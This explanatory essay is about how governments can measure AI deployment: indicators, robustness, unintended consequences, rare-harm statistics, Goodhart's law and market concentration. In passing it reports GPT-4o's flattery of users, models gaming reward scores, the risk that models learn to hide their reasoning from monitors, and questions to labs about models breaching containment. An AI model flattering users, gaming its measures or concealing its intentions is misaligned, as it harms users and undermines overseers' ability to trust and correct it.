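# How to judge whether AI deployment is going well: measuring decentralisation, robustness, interpretability and unintended consequences

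## What policymakers want to know, and what an indicator can tell them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now used in large companies, public services, courts and hospitals, and governments have to decide how to respond to their spread. A minister can speed up deployment, for instance with public contracts, steer it by favouring some uses over others, or restrain it with licensing rules and bans. Each choice goes wrong if the minister misjudges what the technology is doing. Restraint then withholds benefits that people would have had, and promotion multiplies any harm already under way. The minister therefore needs evidence on whether deployment is going well. Governments have a collection of partial measurements, from market shares to accident reports, but no single number is enough, so they need to know what each one measures.

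### Indicators and their kinds

Deployment means putting an AI system to use outside the laboratory, as when a bank lets a chatbot answer its customers. An indicator is a quantity that people measure as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. Nobody can observe "disruption of the labour market by AI", but a statistician can count advertisements for junior jobs and treat a fall as a sign of it.

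How good an indicator is depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. In many studies of AI and jobs, for example, researchers estimate an occupation's "exposure" by judging how many of its tasks AI could perform. The AI Economics Institute (2026), a new British government research body, notes in its prospectus that current estimates of AI's economic impact rest largely on exposure, and that a fuller picture requires evidence of actual deployment. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that participants at a Brussels workshop of economists, civil servants and civil society groups raised a further problem, that people often treat exposure as the risk of losing one's job. The two differ because AI may be able to do a task that no employer has yet given it, and a worker who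 hands a task to AI may spend the time on something else. An exposure score can therefore be a poor measure of who will lose their job even if it is a decent measure of what AI could do.

Measures also differ in where they fall between resources and effects. In a hospital that reads scans with AI, an input measure counts resources such as computing power, data or money. An output measure counts the scans the system has read, and an outcome measure records what changes for people, such as how many cancers the hospital catches early. *Keeping an eye on AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) lists similar things to monitor, and adds the processes that developers follow and externalities, meaning harms to others such as carbon emissions or the loss of skill among users. Inputs and outputs are comparatively easy to count because some company usually has the records already. The minister cares about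 outcomes, which are harder to measure because attributing them to AI requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system (the counterfactual).

Indicators also differ in whether they change before the outcome of interest (leading) or after it (lagging). *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) suggests that inputs can sometimes give earlier warning than performance tests or the monitoring of deployed systems. One of its examples is computer vision, where companies went from training on millions of images to training on billions. Participants in the Brussels workshop gave top priority to the number of junior vacancies, how exposed each occupation is to AI and how widely its workers use it, how AI changes the way firms are organised, and the labour share of GDP, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. These measures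 seem to include both leading and lagging indicators. Junior vacancies probably lead, because an employer can stop advertising posts long before the payroll shrinks, while the labour share changes only once wages and profits have adjusted. But vacancies are also more ambiguous, since they fall in ordinary recessions too.

### Four things to track

Decentralisation is the degree to which many independent actors, rather than a few, own, supply, use and control AI. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor the share of talent, data and computing power that each actor controls, partly to learn whom they would need to regulate. Many organisations can use AI that only a few own. For example, hundreds of employers might buy recruitment software from dozens of vendors who all rent the same underlying model. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected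 Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, note that if a few systems screen CVs for many companies, discrimination may become correlated, so that an applicant whom one employer's software wrongly rejects is also rejected by the next employer's.

Robustness is the degree to which a system, or a society that relies on it, keeps working under error, change or attack. For a single system, one can compare scores on easy and hard tests. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one variant containing natural images that vision systems tend to get wrong and another containing cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. Whittlestone and Clark propose tracking scores on all three. If scores on the ordinary photographs rise while scores on the variants stay flat, capability is improving faster than robustness. For a society, the relevant measure may be a model's availability rather than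 its answers. Stein and colleagues suggest counting the minutes per month in which a model is unavailable, since an outage does more damage as reliance grows. The first risk listed in *Navigating the uncharted*, a statement of priorities from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is overdependence on AI for critical decisions in energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can correctly work out why a model does what it does. A plausible explanation is not enough, because it can be false. A modern model acquires most of its behaviour in training, so developers cannot simply look up the rules behind it. Whittlestone and Clark named interpretability as a trait for which a government might find no established, usable measure, and they wanted the government to help create one if so. Interpretability is easy to confuse with disclosure, which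 is what a developer tells outsiders about a system. The Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training method. Publishing those details would have improved disclosure without explaining why GPT-4 gave a particular answer.

An unintended consequence is an effect of deployment that those who deployed the system did not aim for, whether harmful or welcome, foreseen or not. AISI reports that widely available chatbots have influenced young people toward self-harm, which no company intended. A welcome example would be a transcription tool that a clinic buys to save doctors' time and that also gives deaf patients a written record of the visit. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a national public repository of AI's harms, failures and unintended negative consequences.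 That repository would not include welcome effects like the one at the clinic, and effects that nobody has thought to look for are hard to record whatever the repository's scope.

Decentralisation, robustness and interpretability are conditions that people think make good results more likely, but they are not good results themselves. Twenty competing firms could sell insurers dependable, well-understood software for turning down valid claims, and a country full of such software would do well on all three. One supplier's opaque model, meanwhile, might do a great deal of good for years. The claim that each condition improves people's lives is therefore empirical and needs its own evidence. Looking for unintended consequences measures results directly, but it leaves out the benefits that deployers intended, such as quicker diagnosis, which anyone weighing good against harm also has to count.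 Monitoring the conditions is still useful because it can reveal risks before they cause harm. For example, a government can notice that its hospitals all depend on one supplier before that supplier fails.

### Going well by what standard

Judging whether AI deployment is going well requires some idea of what "well" means. One minister may judge by how people's lives go overall, and another by whether AI is used in ways that respect their rights. Others may put first growth, safety from serious accidents and misuse, or a people's ability to govern itself without depending on a few firms or a foreign power.

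These standards can lead to different judgements of the same undisputed data. According to the European Commission's *Communication on the European Pillar of Social Rights* (2026), the share of firms that took on more staff in 2025 was about 4 percentage points higher among heavy users of AI than among non-users. The Commission also warns that hiring of young people into entry-level jobs may slow in some sectors and occupations. Someone who cares mainly about growth can see this as good news with some difficulties during the transition, while someone who cares mainly about equal opportunity can object that new jobs for experienced staff don't help a graduate who can't get a first job. Better statistics would help to establish whether AI caused the expansion or growing firms are just more likely to buy it, but not how much weight to give the graduate's loss. The Commission also warns about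 reliance on non-European AI in critical infrastructure, and someone who puts self-government first might accept slower growth to avoid that reliance.

The choice of standard also affects what officials measure. The AI Economics Institute (2026) says it is concerned with productivity, labour markets and growth, and that a key consideration is whether regions, income groups, sectors and generations share in the gains. It therefore plans to break its figures down by region, sector and demographic group. An institute that judged only by total output would have little reason to collect these breakdowns.

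### The case for public measurement, 2021 to 2024

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI kept surprising governments, citing commercial face recognition and doctored video among their examples, and that the usual response, convening experts, was too slow and ad hoc. They distinguished measurement, which gathers information to reduce uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to show changes. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project had found that commercial vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted to make such occasional audits continuous, because companies keep updating their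 systems and one that passes a test can fail it months later. They predicted that if governments did not build the capacity to do this, the private sector would pay for measurement that suited its commercial interests.

They proposed that governments test what any customer could buy, and said explicitly that they were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal information.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adopted their definitions two years later. It also called for standardised, mandatory disclosure by companies, for example of the computing power they use, and wanted leading developers to notify the government when they began large training runs. It was sceptical of benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, because a model can score highly if the test questions were in its training data, and because there were no consistent benchmarks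 for wider effects on society. As an example of what a government could achieve, the institute pointed to inflation, which statisticians estimate by combining thousands of prices into one figure that guides policy. This comparison understates the difficulty. Prices share a unit and can naturally be weighted by household spending, but wrongful rejections, hours of downtime and lost skills have no common unit.

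By 2024 the debate had moved from whether to monitor AI to how to connect the information that monitoring produces. Stein and colleagues argued that tests before release cannot fully predict a model's effects, because these depend on how people use it and what tools they attach to it. Three kinds of information would help, and different parties hold them. Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers, can see how much each industry and region uses them. Application developers know what people use them for. Information on impacts and incidents comes from surveys, national statistics and reports of harm. If a region has both heavy AI use and falling employment, researchers need to link usage data to employment data by place, industry and task before they can start testing whether one caused the other.

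Precedents from other industries are encouraging, but not uniformly. The US Food and Drug Administration links doctors' observations to population-wide monitoring of medicines, and can add a warning label or withdraw a drug. Investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries, as Stein and colleagues concede. They also list objections to their own scheme. Usage records contain private conversations, adoption figures are commercially valuable to competitors, and detailed reports of misuse may help others repeat it. Voluntary sharing is flexible but skews the evidence toward companies willing to share, while a legal mandate works only if officials know what to ask for.

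Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. If thousands of people run such a model on their own machines, there is no large host to ask for usage data. A policy that spreads control over AI more widely can therefore make its effects harder to see.

### Who does the work in late 2026

The AI Economics Institute is the nearest thing to an official body for measuring AI's economic effects. The UK Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology launched it in June 2026, with the Nobel Prize-winning economist Simon Johnson as chair, and called it the first government-backed institute of its kind. It does not set policy, but it plans to give government departments dashboards on AI adoption and its economic impact. Its research questions include wages, productivity and market concentration, but its prospectus doesn't cover whether the models themselves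 are robust or interpretable. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement promising to share insights about AI use in the UK.

AISI, set up in November 2023, is better known for testing the most advanced models before their release, but it also has a Societal Resilience team that monitors deployment and plans to develop risk indicators. The team's priorities are overdependence on AI in critical systems, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets. AISI acknowledges that reliable data is lacking on how and why people use advanced AI, and to what effect. To help fill this gap, in March 2026 it published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents as a way to monitor what agents do (AISI, 2026). Agents are systems that carry out tasks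 with some independence.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but points out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published the same month by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British policy. The committee wants AI to spread through the whole economy and thinks this will not happen unless people trust it.

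The European Union has more AI law but less capacity to monitor AI's effect on jobs. In July 2026 the Commission announced a high-level expert group that would write long-term scenarios for employment and consider better tools for monitoring and early warning, but it gave no start date. In mid-October Goodger and Wierzbicka still described the group as a commitment, and they argued for a permanent unit in the Commission's employment department that would publish live dashboards. The scientific panel under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, is already at work. It has 60 experts, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), and advises on general-purpose models and their systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* recorded in November that the panel had helped write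 questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which their models breached containment.

Much of this work relies on information that the companies hold. Goodger and Wierzbicka object that only AI providers can gather comprehensive usage data, and that these companies profit when everyone assumes workplace AI is inevitable. They want researchers to have a legal right of access so that someone outside the companies can check reported adoption against actual use. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan could leave out internal records because a government can buy a face recognition system and test it on photographs, but records of what millions of people ask a chatbot to do are not for sale on the same terms.

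## Why unintended consequences are hard to measure

Even a government with full access to AI companies' records would struggle to measure effects that nobody intended. Sociologists, economists and historians of technology worked out many of the reasons decades before companies deployed chatbots. Some of their arguments apply to AI more strongly than others, and several of the problems they identified have partial remedies.

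### Merton's sources of surprise

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published a paper asking why people's purposeful actions so often have consequences they didn't foresee. Sociologists almost unanimously credit it with starting the debate on unintended consequences, according to *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015).

One source of unintended consequences is ignorance, including ignorance caused by complexity. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so much that it encouraged some to stop taking their medication. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) attribute OpenAI's failure to foresee this partly to how many different things people do with a chatbot.

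Another source is error, typically the assumption that what worked before will work again. Social media companies check posts one at a time, and a safety team that checks chatbot answers the same way may miss harm that builds up across them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find it harder to consider any other explanation.

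Merton also thought that people overlook consequences because they badly want the immediate result, or because they feel bound by their values to act regardless. A company that tunes an assistant to bring users back every day may not ask whom the habit harms. A research group committed to open science might publish a model's parameters on principle, without considering who will run it. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. If experts announce that AI will soon replace radiologists, medical students may choose other specialties and leave hospitals short of radiologists.

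Merton's list of causes explains why people fail to foresee consequences better than why they fail to measure them, but it suggests who should do the measuring. More research can reduce ignorance. When the cause is interest or conviction, the information may already exist but the people who hold it don't want to look, so someone else should do the measuring. Merton also wrote about unanticipated consequences, a narrower subject than unintended ones, which include effects that a company expects and accepts. He warned that investigators would have trouble establishing whether an action caused a consequence, and what people had intended, since people rationalise afterwards.

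### Collingridge's dilemma

People may also discover effects too late to do much about them. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, firms and customers have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

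Regulation since then has gone better than the dilemma suggests. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviewed about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and found the dilemma real but far from absolute. Regulators usually coped when a new technology did harm through a mechanism they already understood, as when a new kind of engine emits familiar pollutants. They also coped with civil aviation and, Parson argues, nuclear power. Nobody could fully calculate those risks, but a limited number of expert organisations ran the systems and could build in several layers of protection. Regulators had more trouble when the mechanism itself was new, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, or when the harm depended on how people reacted to the technology. Parson placed AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, where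 one name covers so many activities that general arguments obscure the differences in their risks.

By this reasoning, the dilemma should be mild for some effects of AI and severe for others. Engineers understand how data centres strain a power grid and can measure the strain. The effect of years of conversation with an assistant on someone's judgement varies from person to person, and nobody has an instrument to measure it.

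Some AI deployments are easier to reverse than others. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o about a week after release, when users complained that it flattered them. But if a hospital has stopped teaching its doctors to read scans unaided, switching off the software won't bring the skill back, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Reversibility is therefore worth measuring directly, for instance by how many days a public service could run without its AI system.

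Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to make mistakes easy to correct rather than try to predict better. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring small units and low fixed costs, choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error, and continuing to scrutinise a technology once it is established. A government buying AI might apply this by signing short contracts, keeping a second supplier and retaining staff who can still do the work by hand. These arrangements cost more because they give up economies of scale. Genus and Stirling add that small, reversible steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change that seem to need fast, sweeping action, and that Collingridge never explained how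 to decide in advance whom a technology affects.

Parson would accept stricter controls on weaker evidence if regulators can loosen them as well as tighten them, and concedes that this moves some power from elected bodies to technical ones. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that public bodies act on the best available evidence, say what is uncertain, monitor the results and revise. These remedies work only if monitoring can distinguish the effects of AI from those of other causes.

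### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how a person would have fared without the AI system, so researchers compare users with non-users. The comparison is only reliable to the extent that the two groups are otherwise similar. Suppose heavy users of chatbots are more isolated than other people. Li and colleagues point out that the chatbot may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the chatbot, or both. Following the same people for several years would help to show which came first, but a divorce during that time could still explain both the isolation and the heavy use.

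A randomised trial can estimate what would have happened without an AI system by letting chance decide who receives it. But the trial needs people who can go without AI, and once nearly every school and employer uses it, non-users are few and unusual. AI also affects people who don't use it, such as those who apply to companies that screen applications with AI. A trial that gave an AI assistant to half of a town's jobseekers might find that they got work faster, even if they were only taking jobs that the other half would have got. The dispute over whether AI has reduced entry-level hiring is largely about how many people companies would have hired without it.

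Simple counts of harm have the same problem. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of chatbots and self-harm in which estimated incidents rise but estimated use rises much faster, so harm per use falls. If, for example, incidents double while use quadruples, the rate halves even though twice as many people are harmed. A regulator needs the rate to judge whether the product has become safer, but a health service needs the total to plan for patients. Applying the framework also involves estimating net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus the harm it prevents. This is the hardest figure to get because records don't show when a chatbot prevents self-harm by persuading someone to ring a crisis line.

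Many of the effects that worry researchers are very small for each person. Suppose an assistant lowers its users' confidence in their own judgement by a hundredth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ). A trial needs about 16/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the conventional 5% significance level. For *d* = 0.01, that is 160,000 people per group. A study based on existing records could be that large, but even a slight difference that already existed between users and non-users would produce a false effect of the same size.

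Li and colleagues argue that even modest effects like these can matter if they persist, reinforce one another or reach a large population. They do not treat every change in a user as damage, and cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions.

Averages can also hide serious harm. If an assistant improves the well-being of 95% of its users by one point and lowers that of the other 5% by ten points, the average still rises by almost half a point. Social media may have similarly uneven effects. In one study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, heavier use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little difference for the rest. The same measurement can also mean different things in different groups. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the example of a jump in session length, which might show healthy engagement among adults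 and emotional dependency among adolescents.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Some harms are severe but rare. Suppose a chatbot causes a mental health crisis in one user in a million each week. Among a billion users, that is 1,000 cases a week, or 52,000 a year, but a developer could test the product for a long time without seeing one.

To rule out a harm rate as high as one per million user-weeks (one user-week is one person using the system for a week) with 95% confidence, a developer needs about three million user-weeks without a case, for instance 58,000 people observed for a year. If each user-week independently carries a chance *p* of harm, the chance of seeing no case in *n* user-weeks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

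Drug safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The rule divides three by the number of observations to give an upper limit on the rate of harm, with about 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the limit can be high. If nobody comes to harm in a four-week trial of 10,000 people, or 40,000 user-weeks, the developer can rule out only rates above 75 per million users a week. Among a billion users, that rate would mean 75,000 people harmed every week.

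A billion users generate three million user-weeks in 0.3% of a single week's use, but it is hard to find out whether the harm occurred in each of those user-weeks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that anyone who reads that a study saw no serious harm ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many people the researchers followed and for how long. If investigators catch only one case in ten, they need thirty million user-weeks instead of three million. A detection rate that low is plausible, because incident reports usually miss many cases.

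Most harms also have other causes, so the count will never be zero. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller's safety in 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a control group of similar size.

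Detecting a small increase in a rare harm requires a very large sample. Suppose ten people in a million have a mental health crisis each week for reasons unrelated to AI, and using a chatbot adds one more. A comparison of users with non-users would then need about 165 million user-weeks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Few organisations other than AI companies and national health systems have records on that scale. The companies have records of who used the chatbot and the health systems have records of who fell ill, but neither has both.

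### Effects nobody has imagined

These calculations can be done only after somebody has named the harm, because an indicator needs a definition of what to count. For example, a hospital that uses an AI scribe, a program that writes up doctors' appointments, could track the scribe's overall accuracy for years without learning that its errors cluster around medicines that patients must take on a schedule. Dai and colleagues use this as an example of a pattern that free-text notes from staff could reveal.

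One proposal would let anyone affected by an AI system report a problem in their own words. An administrator would then group similar reports and act when a pattern emerges. The main precedent is the US reporting system for vaccines, where officials compare how often people report an event after vaccination with how often it normally occurs. If reports of myocarditis, a heart inflammation, are unusually common after one vaccine, officials have reason to investigate, but not yet proof that the vaccine caused it.

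Users already report some unintended consequences on social media, as they did when they exposed GPT-4o's flattery. Dai and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the flattery was easy to publicise. It affected almost everyone and made for funny screenshots. A duller fault that affects only a small group will attract less attention. They also describe an analysis of posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum, where talk of therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have noticed this growth almost as it happened, but couldn't have learned from the posts how common such use was or whether the new model had caused it.

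Open-ended search also has weaknesses. Anyone who looks through thousands of patterns will find some that are due to chance, so a discovery needs a second test on fresh data. People can also report only what they notice, and someone whose judgement has slowly deteriorated may not notice the change. Broad outcome measures such as death rates, school results or general well-being can help, because nobody has to guess the mechanism beforehand, but they can miss harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that quality-of-life scales can't replace a detailed examination of safety, and a national well-being score will barely move if AI badly harms one person in ten thousand.

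### When people act on the indicator

An indicator can become unreliable once people start using it to make decisions. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down when the authorities use it to set policy. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, puts more emphasis on corruption. It holds that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more people will try to manipulate it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which an indicator and the underlying goal can diverge.

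Regressional Goodhart can occur without any misconduct. Suppose a health ministry buys whichever of fifty diagnostic models scores highest on a robustness test. Each score is the model's true robustness plus some random error, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If error accounts for half of the variance in the scores and both parts follow a bell curve, a model that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right in a sense, because the ministry can lower its expectations by the correct amount but can't tell which models were lucky without more testing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the effect is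 weak when errors follow a bell curve. When a few errors are enormous, however, the very highest scores can go with lower true quality. Such an error could occur if a model's training data happened to include the test questions.

In extremal Goodhart, an indicator that is accurate in ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones. Among people who use an assistant for an hour or two a week, longer use is probably a fair sign that they find it useful. If a ministry targets hours of use and raises them to forty a week, the increase may instead be a sign of dependence.

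Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes an indicator that was related to the goal only indirectly. Suppose that public services with many AI suppliers recover faster from outages because well-funded services can afford both extra suppliers and good backup systems. If a government then requires every service to have five suppliers, the backups won't improve, and if all five suppliers rent the same underlying model, one failure will still stop them all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in AI training. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that scores answers may learn to favour length, and training to maximise its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) suggests writing down the causal pathway for each harm before regulating, along with the evidence that would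 distinguish it from rival explanations.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different aims manipulates the measure. If a government awards contracts to companies with few reported incidents, a company can lower its count by making its product safer, but also by defining "incident" more narrowly and making the reporting form hard to find. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this with a story from colonial India, possibly apocryphal, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. AI systems can also be the adversary. According to the 2022 work on reward models, the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scores, but later ones might well manage it. Developers now have to worry that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning will teach it to hide its intentions.

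*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that Goodhart's law wasn't originally about the regressional one. The second objection is fair as history, but the distinctions are still useful for designing indicators, because a statistical correction for luck won't correct for a company hiding its incidents.

The laws also don't imply that every target is useless. Central banks have aimed at consumer price inflation for decades, and the index still tracks prices reasonably well, probably partly because statistical offices collect the prices, rather than central banks or shops. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of these effects depends on how much effort goes into optimising the indicator, so a figure should remain more reliable if nobody's contract or licence depends on it.

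### Designing indicators with this in mind

Some of these problems are much easier to deal with before deployment than after. A government that plans to introduce an AI system in 200 benefit offices can do so in a random order. The offices still waiting serve as a comparison group, and every office gets the system in the end. The government can also test how well staff do the work unaided before the system arrives, since it cannot collect that baseline later.

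Anyone publishing a count of harms should also report how much use it covers and the smallest rate the monitoring could have detected. "No serious incidents in 40,000 user-weeks, which rules out only rates above 75 per million user-weeks" is less reassuring than "no serious incidents", but far more useful to a minister. Analysts should also choose in advance which groups to examine separately, such as children or people with a history of mental illness. If they test twenty groups at the 5% significance level and AI has no effect in any of them, they should still expect about one false alarm.

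It is harder to decide how often to change the indicators. Statisticians need to measure the same thing in the same way for years to see a trend, but a company with money at stake gets better every year at scoring well on a measure it knows. One compromise is to keep a stable set of indicators only for learning, and to base rewards and penalties on audits whose contents change. Companies will object, with some justification, that they can't contest a test they haven't seen, so the auditor should publish each test after retiring it.

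An open reporting channel needs staff who can follow up recurring complaints and turn them into something they can count, and someone with the authority to act. An agency can decide before launch which findings would make it suspend a system, while it still has another supplier and employees who remember how to do the job without the system.

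## Market and ownership data: how concentrated AI is

Decentralisation has been measured for longer than robustness, interpretability or unintended consequences. Competition authorities have calculated market concentration for decades, and sales leave records even when nobody is studying AI. The formulas are simple. People who disagree about whether a few firms dominate AI mostly disagree about the inputs, such as whether to count revenue or users, and whether to treat two companies with financial ties as separate.

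### The formulas

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single firm has an HHI of 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten firms at 10% each has an HHI of 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. A market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms. Some researchers write shares as fractions instead of percentages, so their HHI runs from 0 to 1 and the equivalent number of firms is 1/HHI.

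US competition agencies use the index to help decide which mergers deserve scrutiny. Since 2023, their guidelines have classed a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, the score of a market with about 5.6 equal-sized firms. Under the 2010 guidelines, the threshold was 2,500. The threshold is a policy choice, and it is legal for a company to operate in a market above it, but it is a convenient reference point.

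A simpler measure is the combined share of the largest firms, such as the top three or the top 10%. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how that share is divided among them. Three firms with 21% each have the same combined share as one firm with 61% and two with 1% each, but the first group adds about 1,300 to the HHI and the second about 3,700.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is the average difference in share between all pairs of firms, divided by twice the average share. The coefficient is 0 if all firms have equal shares and close to 1 if one of many firms has everything. It doesn't reflect the number of firms, so two equal firms and a thousand equal firms both score 0.

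The Gini and the HHI can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose four firms each hold a quarter of a market, and 96 tiny newcomers then together take 1% of it. The Gini jumps from 0 to 0.95, as if the market had become much more concentrated. The HHI drops slightly, from 2,500 to about 2,450, because the four big firms have lost a little market share.

### Revenue, users and usage

The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimates that companies earned about $20.7 billion from large language models in the first quarter of 2026. Its revenue and monthly user estimates give very different pictures of the same companies.

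| Company | Share of revenue (%) | Squared | Share of monthly users (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 31.4 | 986 | 1.6 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 29.0 | 841 | 22.2 | 491 |
| Google | 12.1 | 146 | 18.5 | 341 |
| Microsoft | 7.2 | 52 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Meta | 1.4 | 2 | 24.6 | 607 |
| Seven other named companies | 14.0 | 47 | 28.7 | 157 |
| **HHI** | | **about 2,075** | | **about 1,605** |

Measured by revenue, the market is as concentrated as one with 4.8 equal firms, which is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares alone are enough to exceed that threshold. Measured by users, the market is as concentrated as one with 6.2 equal firms, which is below the threshold. The user shares are rough because a person who uses three chatbots is counted three times.

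Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets a lower figure still, using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider there had 19% of usage and no other reached 16%, for an HHI of about 1,150, equivalent to 8.7 equal-sized firms. But people who choose a service for switching between models are probably unusually willing to switch. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that OpenRouter's users and selection of models are limited, and that its figures are skewed toward models developers can't reach elsewhere. Chinese developers had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter, while the five Chinese companies that Counterpoint names earned less than 12% of revenue. Low prices may explain part of this gap, since a cheap model can be used heavily and still bring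 in little revenue.

The revenue figure has problems too. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion during the same quarter. If growth was steady, Anthropic's sales for the quarter were about $4.4 billion, whereas Counterpoint's numbers imply about $6.5 billion. With the lower number, the HHI is about 1,900, only just above the threshold.

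A global figure also assumes that customers everywhere choose among the same companies. If few American or European businesses would consider switching to Baidu or Tencent, the market for those businesses is smaller than the global one. Leaving out the five Chinese companies raises the revenue HHI to about 2,600. Economists have had the same problem defining markets in other industries. Akimitsu cites one study in which concentration in American product markets rose nationally from 1990 to 2014 but fell locally.

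Which measure of market share to use depends on the question. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can pay for the next generation of models, and user numbers are better for judging whose chatbot shapes what the public reads. Developer usage suggests how easily a business could find another supplier.

### Further up the supply chain

AI companies depend on cloud providers, which depend on chipmakers, which depend on a few makers of specialised equipment. Akimitsu calculated the HHI at each of these layers, mostly from 2025 market data, and found much more concentration among hardware suppliers than among model developers.

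| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models on OpenRouter | 19% (largest provider) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (largest three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (largest three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

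Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Packaging joins this memory and the processor into a working unit. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Akimitsu gives no HHI for AI chips themselves, but one firm supplies about 86% of them, and that share alone would put the HHI at at least about 7,400.

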